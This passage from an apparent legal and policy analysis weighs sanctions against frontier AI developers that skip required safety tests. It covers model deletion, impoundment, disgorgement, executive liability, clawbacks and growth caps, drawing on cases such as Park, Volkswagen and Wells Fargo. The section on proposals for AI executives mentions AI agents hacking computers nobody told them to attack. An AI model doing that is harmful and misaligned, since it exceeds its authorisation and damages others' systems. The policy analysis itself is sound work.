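In the most recent case, the facial recognition company Clarifai deleted data without being ordered to. The dating site OkCupid had given it about three million users' photos in 2014. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match in March 2026. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) explains that they paid nothing because the FTC could not fine them for a first offence of this type. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but Clarifai certified on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It later told a member of Congress, Lori Trahan, that it had also deleted the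 models trained on them.

In these cases, the FTC relied mainly on the companies' own statements to verify deletion. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, and FTC orders generally require sworn compliance reports. Executives have a reason to take the task seriously because a false statement is a crime. But no public evidence shows that the FTC searched any of these companies' servers. Cambridge Analytica had already filed for bankruptcy and never answered the complaint, so hardly anyone was left to carry out the order.

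The deletions also seem to have cost the companies little. Everalbum had closed its app, and its successor company said it had already released a new facial recognition model that used none of the app's photos. Rite Aid had stopped using its system about three years before the order. Clarifai deleted its models 12 years after it received the photos. These cases show that the FTC can obtain deletion by agreement, but they provide little evidence of what would happen if it tried to make a company delete its best-selling product. The company would probably fight the order in court.

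The FTC may not seek model deletion soon. Commissioner Mark Meador said in 2026 that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* cites this as a sign that the agency might drop the remedy.

### Deleting a frontier model

The FTC's reasoning fits best when the breach produced the whole model, for example if a frontier developer trained it on stolen medical records or after a regulator had forbidden the training run. If the developer trained the model lawfully and then skipped a required test, the breach produced only the early release, and a court would have to justify deleting the model as a punishment.

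Deletion would also be an unreliable punishment. Suppose the untested model earns $750 million in profit a month, and the developer would need four months and $2 billion to train a replacement. Deletion six months after release would cost the developer $5 billion. With a 25% chance of a sanction, the expected cost is $1.25 billion. Adding full disgorgement raises it to $3.25 billion, which still leaves the developer with an expected net gain of $4.75 billion. If the deletion order came two years after release, the developer would probably have retired the model already and would lose almost nothing by deleting it.

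Some of the gain from a model survives its deletion. Customers who signed up because the model was first may stay when the developer moves them to its successor. If investors paid more for the developer's shares because it was ahead, the developer keeps the money it raised, and employees who sold shares keep their proceeds. Engineers also remember which training methods worked. Much of the cost of a new model goes into failed experiments, so rebuilding a deleted model may cost far less than building it did.

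Destroying every copy is also difficult. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The developer may have copies in several data centres, in backups and with cloud companies that sell the model on its behalf. An inspector can check known storage and access logs, but cannot prove that nobody has kept a copy. Running a large model for millions of customers takes a lot of hardware and is hard to hide, so a deletion order would stop public sales much more reliably than secret internal use.

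Deletion achieves very little if the developer has published the model's weights. Anybody who downloaded them can keep using the model, and an order against the developer could only stop it from hosting or improving its own copy. Disgorgement would not make up for this, because a company that gives a model away may have little direct profit from it. A developer that feared a deletion order might publish the weights first, so a regulator would need the power to forbid publication during an investigation.

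Deleting a model would also harm users who did nothing wrong. A hospital may have built its record-keeping around the model, and a software company may have spent months adapting it to its own product. A judge could give them six months to switch to another model, but the developer would keep earning money during that time, so the court should take the profits from that period. Without such an arrangement, judges may decide that deletion is too harsh to order, and developers will expect them to decide this.

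### Tracing the gain into later models

Developers train new models on an older model's answers, which is called *distillation*. They also use the older model to grade the new models' work and to write some of the training software. A deletion order that named only the older model would leave the new models and the software in place.

The Cambridge Analytica order covered work that originated "in whole or in part" from the data. Applied to a frontier developer, those words could reach every later model that had learned from even a few of the first one's answers. After several generations, that might be everything the company sells. A narrow order has the opposite weakness, because the developer could train a successor on the first model's answers, delete the original and carry on. (The section "Cases of licence revocation, growth caps and debarment" covers the FRONTIER Act's clause on derived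 models.)

A court can divide money more finely than it can divide a model. Thomas's concurrence in *Sripetch*, as the National Law Review describes it, contrasts disgorgement with older remedies that required a plaintiff to trace specific property into the defendant's hands. Disgorgement is a personal debt, so a court only has to estimate how much of the later profit resulted from the breach, without tracing what the second model took from the first.

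That estimate could vary widely. Suppose the developer unlawfully trained a model, and that model's answers made up a tenth of its successor's training examples. The successor earns $10 billion. Dividing those earnings by the volume of examples would assign $1 billion to the breach. But if the developer could have bought equally good examples from contractors for $200 million, the breach was worth $200 million. If nobody else could have supplied them and the successor would have come out six months later, the breach was worth six months of profit, or $4.5 billion at $750 million a month.

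Disgorgement should be measured against what the developer would have earned without the breach, but the developer holds nearly all the evidence about that. Existing law helps a little, since in SEC cases the agency only has to approximate the profit reasonably, and the defendant then has to show that the figure is wrong. A safety law could go further by requiring developers to record which models' outputs they used in training. If the records were missing, the court could presume that a later model was derived from the unlawful one, which would also remove the advantage of keeping poor records.

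### Impounding instead of destroying

A court could instead impound the model. The developer would hand an encrypted copy to a custodian, delete its own copies and lose access until the court released it. Impounding works particularly well when a developer has skipped a test, because the developer could recover the model by passing the test. If an appeal court found that the developer had complied all along, it could also return the model, although the developer would not recover the sales lost in the meantime. Researchers and injured users could still have the model examined, whereas deletion would destroy evidence they might need.

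Like disgorgement, impounding the model for 60 days because the developer skipped a 60-day test deters too little when detection is uncertain. Suppose that 60 days off the market costs the developer $8 billion in lost sales and departing customers, as much as it gained by releasing early. With a 25% chance of a sanction, the model would have to stay impounded for 240 days for the expected loss to match the gain, and that could be most of its commercial life. The order might need to be even longer, because the developer could keep many of its customers by offering them an older model.

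Impounding a model has its own dangers. The custodian would hold a model that might be able to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and thieves would have one more place to steal it from. A government custodian might also be tempted to use the model. The custodian would therefore need security at least as good as the developer's, and the court would need to forbid any use beyond testing and evidence.

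A developer can also weaken the effect of either order by releasing its next model sooner. Impounding one model for 240 days would have little effect on a company that could release a better one after 90. An order meant to cancel a developer's lead over rivals would also have to cover successor models, or limit what the company could release for a time. Such an order would be closer to suspending a licence than to taking back a profit.

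## Cases of executive liability

Disgorgement, deletion and impounding all take something from the company, but the executive in the earlier example, who earns a $20 million bonus for releasing the model on time, might lose very little. There are theoretical reasons to penalise such people directly, and the study of New England bankers found that those with more of their own wealth at risk ran safer banks. Legislators have put the idea into practice in several ways, which differ mainly in what a prosecutor or regulator has to prove.

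Suppose the developer skips its 60-day test. An executive who told staff to fake the test logs would be liable for an intentional act, and the prosecutor would have to prove intent. Some laws also make an executive who was in charge of testing and let the breach happen liable for failing to prevent it. If the executive has a duty to certify that the developer completed the test, the offence is signing a false certification. A regulator or board can also take away the executive's bonus or job, sometimes without proving personal fault.

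### Liability for failing to prevent a breach

American food and drug law goes unusually far in punishing executives for violations they failed to prevent. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a small Buffalo drug company that had shipped mislabelled medicines, without proof that he knew about the shipments. *United States v. Park* (1975) applied the same rule to John Park, who ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, and Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) notes that an officer can still avoid conviction by showing that he was powerless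 to prevent the violation.

Under the *responsible corporate officer doctrine*, prosecutors don't have to prove what an executive knew, which is the hardest part of most white-collar cases. But the punishments have been light. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the president of a supermarket chain paid a $250 fine. A first offence under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the law he was convicted under, is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison.

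In 2007 Purdue Frederick, the company behind the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction and agreed to pay about $600 million. Its chief executive, top lawyer and former medical chief pleaded guilty as responsible officers. They paid $34.5 million between them and received probation and community service. The government also barred them from federal health programmes for 12 years, though an appeals court later told it to justify the length. These penalties did not prevent further offences, and in 2020 Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to felonies covering the years from 2007 to 2017.

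Two executives did go to jail in a later case. Eggs from Jack DeCoster's Iowa company caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010 that sickened nearly 2,000 people by the official count. He and his son Peter, who helped run the company, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours without admitting that they had known about the contamination, and a judge sentenced each to three months. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016 by two votes to one. One judge in the majority stressed that the DeCosters had themselves been negligent, so it is unclear whether a court would jail a careful executive for a subordinate's breach.

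Light sentences help make criminal liability without fault legally acceptable. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined such liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. Congress could probably make skipping a required safety test a misdemeanour of this kind, but it would find it harder to impose a ten-year prison sentence without requiring prosecutors to prove a guilty state of mind.

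### Signing for what the company says

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to sign its annual and quarterly reports. They must certify that they know of no material misstatement and have evaluated the company's internal controls. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to 10 years in prison, and wilfully certifying one carries up to 20.

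The first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy had vouched for the accounts by signing them, but the jury still had to decide whether he knew they were false. He said the finance chiefs had deceived him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count.

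A certificate for an AI developer would work best if it stated simple facts. An executive who signs that the developer ran a named test for 60 days, and attaches the logs, can hardly claim later to have misunderstood. A statement that "the risks are acceptable" would be much harder to prove false. Having to sign also gives the executive a reason to ask questions beforehand. Many listed companies now make lower managers sign similar statements to their superiors, which reveals problems but also gives the chief executive somebody to blame.

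Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the lead auditor must certify the results of the yearly audit, and the licensed verifier must certify that its report is accurate and omits nothing material. Both are outsiders, and no executive at the developer has to sign anything comparable. Legislators could fix that by adding one clause, which would be useful because the executive knows far more than the auditor about what the company left out.

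### The British regime for senior managers

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to show that any particular person was responsible for a bank's failure. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, makes firms assign responsibility in advance. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and the firm must give regulators a written statement of that manager's responsibilities. If the firm then breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped this requirement before the regime took effect.

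In the seven years to April 2023, regulators fined only two senior bankers under the regime. Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, paid £642,430 in 2018 for trying to unmask a whistleblower. Carlos Abarca, the technology chief of TSB, paid £81,620 in 2023 for failing to check that a supplier was ready before the bank moved its customers to a new computer system. The move locked many customers out of their accounts. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million. Most later cases have concerned executives' own honesty, so Abarca's is still the clearest example of a fine for poor oversight. No one had been prosecuted by the end of 2025 for the separate offence of recklessly causing a bank to fail, which carries up to seven years in prison.

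When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved people's behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and there was no comparison group. The regime could still plausibly have changed behaviour without many fines, because an executive who is named as responsible for a duty has a reason to do it properly.

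The government decided that the regime had become too burdensome and in July 2025 proposed halving its administrative cost, partly by letting firms fill some senior posts without advance approval. The written allocation of responsibilities, the part most worth copying in an AI law, is cheap by comparison. A frontier developer has perhaps a dozen people who could stop a release, so regulators would have far fewer statements to read.

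### Taking back pay

A *clawback* makes an executive repay a bonus. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, Sarbanes-Oxley lets the SEC recover a year's bonuses and profits from selling company shares from the chief executive and finance chief, even if they were not involved. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. Since 2023, listed companies have also had to recover any incentive pay that executives received because of an accounting error in the previous three years.

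Boards can go further if the contract allows it. After Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts that customers might not have wanted, its board took back or cancelled about $69 million in pay from the chief executive, John Stumpf, and $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches. But the board acted only after a public scandal, and it had paid both executives well while the practice continued.

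Clawbacks have the same weakness as disgorgement. If the chance of a sanction is 25%, the executive would have to lose $80 million to offset the $20 million bonus, so the clawback would have to cover four years of such bonuses. This is easier if the company defers the bonuses, because it can then withhold money it still holds instead of suing for money the executive has spent. British rules have required banks to defer part of senior bankers' bonuses for this reason, though in 2025 regulators shortened the minimum deferral period to four years.

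What triggers a clawback also matters. The American rules cover only errors in a company's accounts, so an executive who skipped a safety test would keep the whole bonus as long as the revenue figures were right. Executives also adapt to a narrow trigger. Lilian Chan and three colleagues found in a 2015 article that companies with voluntary clawbacks manipulated their accounting less but did more to raise reported profits in other ways, such as cutting research spending. An AI clawback that covered only one named test could similarly lead executives to neglect other tests.

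### Who has gone to prison

The United States has imprisoned managers for price-fixing more consistently than for most other corporate crimes. The average sentence rose from eight months in the 1990s to 20 months in the 2000s, and the share of convicted individuals sent to prison rose from 37% to 62%. In 2020 a judge sentenced Christopher Lischewski, the head of the tuna company Bumble Bee, to 40 months. Bumble Bee had paid a reduced fine because it was short of money, so his prison sentence added a penalty beyond what the company could pay.

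Prosecutors don't always win these cases. American prosecutors charged ten executives in the chicken industry, but two juries could not agree on a verdict, and a third acquitted the last five defendants in 2022. Britain has had a criminal cartel offence since 2003 and has convicted only a handful of people. American prosecutors get most of their convictions through leniency deals, which would not help against a developer that acted alone in skipping a test.

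Other disasters and frauds show how unevenly punishment falls within a company:

| Case | What the company paid | Heaviest individual sentence | Person at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's emissions fraud | $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties | Seven years, for a manager based in Michigan | American charges in 2018; German trial broken off |
| Upper Big Branch mine explosion, 2010 | $209 million settlement | 42 months, for the head of another subsidiary | One year |
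| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | $4 billion to end the criminal case against BP | Probation | No charges |

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only during official tests. American judges sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and Oliver Schmidt, who had dealt with regulators, to seven years. The former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. A German court began trying him in 2024 but stopped when he was injured in an accident. In 2025 it convicted four other former managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison. Rupert Stadler, who had run Volkswagen's Audi brand, confessed in an earlier trial and received a suspended sentence.

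Don Blankenship, who ran Massey Energy, is one of the few heads of a large American company to go to prison over safety. An explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 men. Blankenship followed the mine closely, receiving production reports every half hour, which helped prosecutors show that he knew about its constant violations. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to break safety rules but acquitted him of the more serious charges of making false statements to investors and regulators. He received the maximum sentence of one year, because American mining law treats a wilful safety violation as a misdemeanour. A conviction for misleading investors could have brought a sentence many years longer.

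The Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter, but most of the cases against individuals failed. Prosecutors charged the two BP supervisors on the rig with manslaughter and later dropped those charges. One supervisor pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour and received probation, and a jury acquitted the other. The supervisors were the last of many people at three companies whose decisions had made the well dangerous.

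*The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), by the law professor Brandon Garrett, examined 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which federal prosecutors settled with a company instead of convicting it. Prosecutors charged officers or employees of the company in only 34% of these cases, and most of the 414 people charged were not senior executives. Sometimes there may have been nobody to charge, because a company can be guilty through the combined acts of people who each did little wrong.

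In the earlier example, the authorities have a 25% chance of discovering the skipped test. If prosecutors then charge somebody 34% of the time, which is Garrett's figure, the executive's chance of facing charges is at most 8.5%. To cancel out the $20 million bonus, the personal penalty would have to seem as bad to the executive as losing about $235 million. A year in prison might seem that bad to some people, but an executive who has noticed that colleagues rarely face charges may discount the threat further.

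### What blunts a personal penalty, and how to restore it

Companies often indemnify their executives, which means paying their legal bills and damages. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, generally allows this if the executive acted in good faith. Courts may make an unwilling company pay. In 2015 a Delaware judge ordered the new owner of Massey Energy to keep paying for the defence of Don Blankenship, Massey's former chief executive. Companies can also reward executives afterwards for their loyalty. The attorney general of Massachusetts alleged that Purdue's board voted to pay millions of dollars to two of the executives who had pleaded guilty.

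British financial regulators forbid firms from paying an employee's fine, and the American clawback rule forbids companies from reimbursing executives for the pay they recover. An AI law could likewise forbid developers from paying an executive's penalty, while still letting them pay for a lawyer, since innocent executives need a defence. Reimbursement disguised as a bonus is harder to stop, so the ban should cover any payment meant to offset the penalty.

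Directors' and officers' insurance covers most of what indemnification does not. The policies usually exclude deliberate fraud only once there is a final judgment, and most cases settle before then. In a 2021 settlement over the emissions scandal, Winterkorn agreed to pay Volkswagen about €11 million and the insurers about €270 million. Outside directors are nearly completely protected. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages with their own money.

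German law makes the directors of listed companies bear at least 10% of a loss themselves, up to a limit of at least one and a half times their yearly salary. That limit is small for someone with $50 million in shares, and executives can buy separate insurance to cover the part they must bear. British regulators ban insuring fines altogether, which is simpler, and nobody can insure against a prison sentence.

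**Diffuse decisions.** If the research head thought the security team had approved a release, and the security team thought the chief executive had, each can truthfully deny making the decision. Britain addresses this by having one person named for each duty beforehand. The FRONTIER Act takes a small step in this direction by requiring auditors to assess how the developer has designated and empowered the senior staff who carry out its safety framework. The Act would be stronger if it required the named person to have the authority to stop a release.

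Blame can fall on managers below the chief executive. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of hiding a data breach from the FTC. The judge gave him probation and asked why prosecutors had not charged Uber's then chief executive, who had known that the company paid the hackers. A frontier developer could likewise make its head of safety the person responsible for everything. A better rule would hold whoever has the final say over a release responsible for it and protect a head of safety who had objected in writing.

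**Proof of knowledge.** Scrushy's acquittal shows that claiming ignorance can help an executive avoid conviction. American courts already treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Written sign-off makes such avoidance harder, as would a duty to report serious test failures to the named executive and record that the reports were delivered. Legislators can also lower the standard from knowledge to negligence, at least for fines and bans from office. The Park doctrine sets an even lower standard, but mostly for misdemeanours.

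### Proposals for AI executives

American state laws on frontier AI penalise the company, whereas the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a hacking law, can send a person to prison. But the Act is hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors must show the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who once led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not use the current statute for these cases. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, disagreed because he thought only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly claim not to have known its agents might do this.

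Kajunju's argument gets stronger with each incident, but knowing that a model can hack is different from knowing that it will attack a particular computer on a particular day. A court might find that the first proves recklessness but does not meet the hacking law's requirements.

The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by punishing disobedience. Anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, or wilfully directs or induces someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. The government would serve the order in writing, so a chief executive could hardly deny knowing about it. This is the strongest personal penalty in any of the AI laws and bills covered so far, and it makes up for much of the weakness of the $10 million daily fine on the company, which a large developer could afford.

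The bill also applies that daily fine to anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer, which arguably includes executives. Two days of fines would cancel the $20 million bonus.

An executive risks prison under the criminal clause, however, only for defying an order, and the Secretary of Commerce must first decide that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An executive who skipped the 60-day test, hid the results and released the model would not risk prison under the clause before defying such an order. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models.

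Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend federal hacking law to create liability for the harm itself. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes two standards. A company or person operating an agent would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

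"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is unusually low for a serious crime. After the incidents of 2026, every frontier developer should know that its agents can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Murphy said that executives could go to jail, but the terms as 葉 reports them cover developers and operators. If the developer is a company, a prosecutor would have to connect a particular executive to the missing safeguards, and the bill would be more effective if it defined that connection.

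Slabe proposes a different offence, modelled on a British law against failing to prevent fraud. If the prosecution proved that a company's AI system had caused serious harm, the company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. The company would have to prove this because it holds the evidence. But the offence convicts the company, so the executive in the example would lose little unless the law added a separate duty for officers. Slabe helped to introduce workplace manslaughter laws in Australia that include such a duty, with up to 25 years in prison for officers whose negligence causes a death.

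Some investors want personal liability too. *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026) is by an investor in Anthropic and xAI. He used to run a company selling hair-growth supplements, which come under the same food and drug law as Park's warehouse. Tsetis writes that the risk of personal liability made him worry about dangers that were not on any checklist and made him willing to delay a product. One founder's memory is not strong evidence, but he is arguing for a rule that could cost him money. He wants the law to punish leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems, ignore their safety teams or hide problems, but not those whose systems fail despite their care.

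### Objections

Executives bear a whole prison sentence but receive only a small part of a good model's value to the public, so they may delay useful releases to protect themselves. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports a related worry from Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, who both stressed the need to keep up with China at a hearing on 30 September. As with very large fines, the objection about delayed releases is strongest when duties are vague. Legislators could reserve prison for breaches of clear duties, such as obeying a written order to withdraw a model, and use smaller fines, clawbacks or bans from office for breaches of other duties.

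Personal liability could also make staff less candid. Engineers might stop writing down their concerns, and executives might prefer not to receive them, much as DuPont's managers preferred not to fund research. American aviation partly addresses this problem by usually sparing pilots a penalty if they report their own accidental mistakes to a NASA-run system within ten days. An AI law could similarly protect engineers who report a problem, while making executives liable for ignoring the report. Executives would still have a reason to discourage reports, so the law would also need to let staff send them to the regulator.

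Careful people might refuse the posts that carry liability, leaving them to people who worry less about risk. This danger is greatest for head of safety posts, whose holders can see the problems but often can't stop a release. Many security officers took Sullivan's conviction as a warning about their own jobs. Giving the named person a veto over releases would help, as would a defence for anyone who took reasonable steps. British banks have continued to fill their senior posts since 2016, and recent complaints there have mostly been about paperwork and slow approvals. This suggests that the threat of fines doesn't leave posts empty, but Britain has not tested the effect of frequent prison sentences.

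The objection that deserves most weight in drafting is the risk of political prosecution. The president can dismiss both the Secretary of Commerce and the Attorney General, so a government could order a disfavoured company's model off the market and threaten its leaders with prison. The FRONTIER Act contains safeguards. The Secretary must tell Congress about an order within three days and state the factual basis for a final order in writing. A final order lapses after 90 days unless there is a new finding, and the company can challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

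A provisional order can last up to 45 days, during which courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. Under the bill, the validity of a final order "may not be reexamined" in an enforcement action, which may mean that an executive on trial could not argue that the order was unlawful. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944) because the defendants had a separate chance to challenge the rules. Congress could keep the order immediately binding but require a judge to confirm it within a few days, before anyone could go to prison for defying it.

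## Cases of licence revocation, growth caps and debarment

Instead of fining a company for a breach, a regulator can restrict or stop its business by revoking its licence, capping its growth or excluding it from government contracts (debarment). These sanctions cost the company more when more profit is at stake, and legislators don't have to estimate that profit. If the hypothetical developer's model turned out to be worth twice as much as expected, an order taking it off the market would cost the developer twice as much, while a fine set in advance would be only half of what was needed.

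A company can still price in one of these sanctions if the sanction is unlikely enough. Skipping the 60-day test would gain the developer's owners $8 billion, while revocation could cost them their whole $400 billion stake, so revocation would deter them if they thought its probability was above 2%. A fine that took all the company's $40 billion in cash would deter them only if they thought its probability was above 20%.

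These sanctions can also work on companies that ignore threats. A developer close to bankruptcy has little left to lose, and an overconfident one may not believe that anything will go wrong, but neither can sell a model while a regulator keeps it off the market. Criminologists call this *incapacitation*. Prison stops a burglar from breaking into houses for a few years even if the threat of prison never worried him. Incapacitation begins only when the regulator acts, whereas deterrence may work without the regulator ever carrying out the threat, as long as companies believe it beforehand. Incapacitation also fails if somebody else takes over the dangerous work.

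### Arthur Andersen and the "corporate death penalty"

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron. In October 2001 its staff began shredding Enron documents after the SEC opened an inquiry. According to *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003), lighter sanctions had already failed to change the firm. Four months before Enron's problems became public, Andersen had settled an SEC fraud case over its audits of Waste Management, paying a $7 million fine and accepting a permanent injunction. By then it had promoted one of the partners whom the SEC suspended over those audits, and he had devised the document policy at the centre of the shredding dispute.

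Prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen as a firm with obstructing justice in March 2002. SEC rules disqualify a convicted firm from auditing public companies unless the agency grants a waiver, and the SEC would not promise one. Clients left before the trial. The jury convicted Andersen in June, and by the end of August its American workforce had fallen from 28,000 to under 3,000. In 2005, after the firm had collapsed, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because, as the Cato Institute describes, the judge's instructions had let the jury convict on almost no proof of guilty intent.

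Arthur Andersen's collapse made prosecutors less willing to charge large companies. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* describes how defence lawyers used the story of thousands of innocent people losing their jobs to argue that the government should rarely charge a company. Prosecutors turned to deferred prosecution agreements, under which they drop the charge if the company pays and reforms. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG admitted selling illegal tax shelters and paid $456 million under one of these agreements. KPMG's collapse would have left only three large audit firms.

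The fear that a conviction will destroy a company may be exaggerated. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, followed publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* reports that, of the 51 companies, 36 were still trading on the same exchange under the same name, 11 had merged or been bought on good terms, and four had failed for other reasons.

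This is useful evidence, but prosecutors chose which companies to convict. If they gave deferred prosecution agreements to the companies most likely to collapse, the 51 they convicted were more likely to survive. The sample is also small. Even if conviction caused 5% of companies to fail, there would be a 7% chance of seeing no failures among 51. Markoff accepts that some companies are at risk, and would keep deferred prosecution agreements for cases where a conviction threatens the company's core business.

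Andersen was such a case because it sold the credibility of its signature, and the law barred it from signing. A frontier developer's customers buy a working model, and most would probably stay after a conviction if they could still lawfully use the model. Conviction alone is therefore unlikely to destroy a developer, but a law that barred convicted developers from selling models could.

Since 1992, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, has had to hold a hearing on whether to revoke a bank's charter if the bank is convicted of money laundering. No large bank appears to have lost its charter this way. TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in a money-laundering case in October 2024, but the charge was conspiracy, which did not trigger the hearing. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused prosecutors of choosing that charge to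 protect the bank.

### Caps on banks and on Boeing

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it had repaired its governance and risk management. Executives expected to finish the repairs in about a year, but the cap lasted more than seven. Levitt reports in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* that more analysts raised their ratings of the bank than lowered them in the months after the Fed imposed the cap.

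The asset cap on Wells Fargo cost the bank about $39 billion in profits by one measure, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed* (2025). That is about ten times the $3.7 billion in penalties and refunds that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered in 2022, the bank's largest settlement of the period. The estimate assumes that Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown in line with its major rivals. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* reports that the assets of other large American banks grew by between 18.5% and 141.8% while the cap was in force. The $39 billion figure is probably too high, because a bank in the middle of a scandal might have fallen behind even without a cap.

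The cost also varied from year to year, because a growth cap costs a company very little when it does not want to grow. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* reports that the bank's net interest income fell 18% in the second quarter of 2020, and that its finance chief estimated the damage might have been half as large without the cap. The Wealth Advisor's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually* quotes the chief executive, Charlie Scharf, as later saying that the cap was "not a material limitation" at the time because of trends in deposits and loan demand, but that it had been one and would be again.

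The cap did force extensive repairs. Levitt describes a branch manager who found a pile of unopened deposit bags in a closet, which led the bank to discover that it lacked an adequate system for processing customers' deposits promptly. It had to check thousands of processes for similar gaps. It also hired thousands of people to oversee risk. Panels scored executives' fixes from 1 to 100 and sent back the poor ones. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025 after an outside review and its own assessment, and ended the rest of the order in March 2026.

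It is less certain that customers are now safer. The Federal Reserve's *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction* (2025) cites better governance and risk management, not a measured fall in harm. *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* (Muccigrosso, 2025) points out that the bank had reached an agreement with the OCC over weak controls against money laundering less than a year before the cap ended. But regulators were watching Wells Fargo unusually closely, so they would have found more problems there than at a similar bank.

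In October 2024 an analyst asked Citigroup's chief executive whether the bank was under a secret asset cap, and she gave a vague answer. Citigroup's shares had fallen 5% by the time she denied it. Investors evidently feared a cap, which gives bank executives a reason to avoid one, but the fall in the share price doesn't show that the threat of a cap improved any bank's compliance.

That same month, the OCC capped the assets of TD Bank's two American subsidiaries at $434 billion. According to an OCC fact sheet (2024), if the bank misses its deadlines for repairing its anti-money-laundering controls, the OCC can make it cut its assets by up to 7%, or about $30 billion, and by up to another 7% for each further year it fails to comply. TD also needs OCC approval to open branches or offer some new products, and its board must justify its spending on repairs before paying a dividend.

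This cap has been less of a burden. It does not cover TD's Canadian business or its American capital markets business (Fortune, 2024), and TD sold low-yielding assets to make room for more profitable ones. *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* (Place, 2026) reports that profits in the bank's American division were growing rapidly by August 2026 and that it planned 100 new branches there. *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the remediation was still under way in December.

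In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX during a flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then capped production of the plane at 38 a month. For more than a year the cap cost Boeing little, because a strike and the company's own quality checks kept production below that limit. The cap mainly stopped Boeing from rushing to catch up once the strike ended. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after reviewing the production lines. Airlines bore some of the cost of the slower output, and Ryanair cut its passenger forecast because its planes were late.

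### What a cap on an AI developer would need

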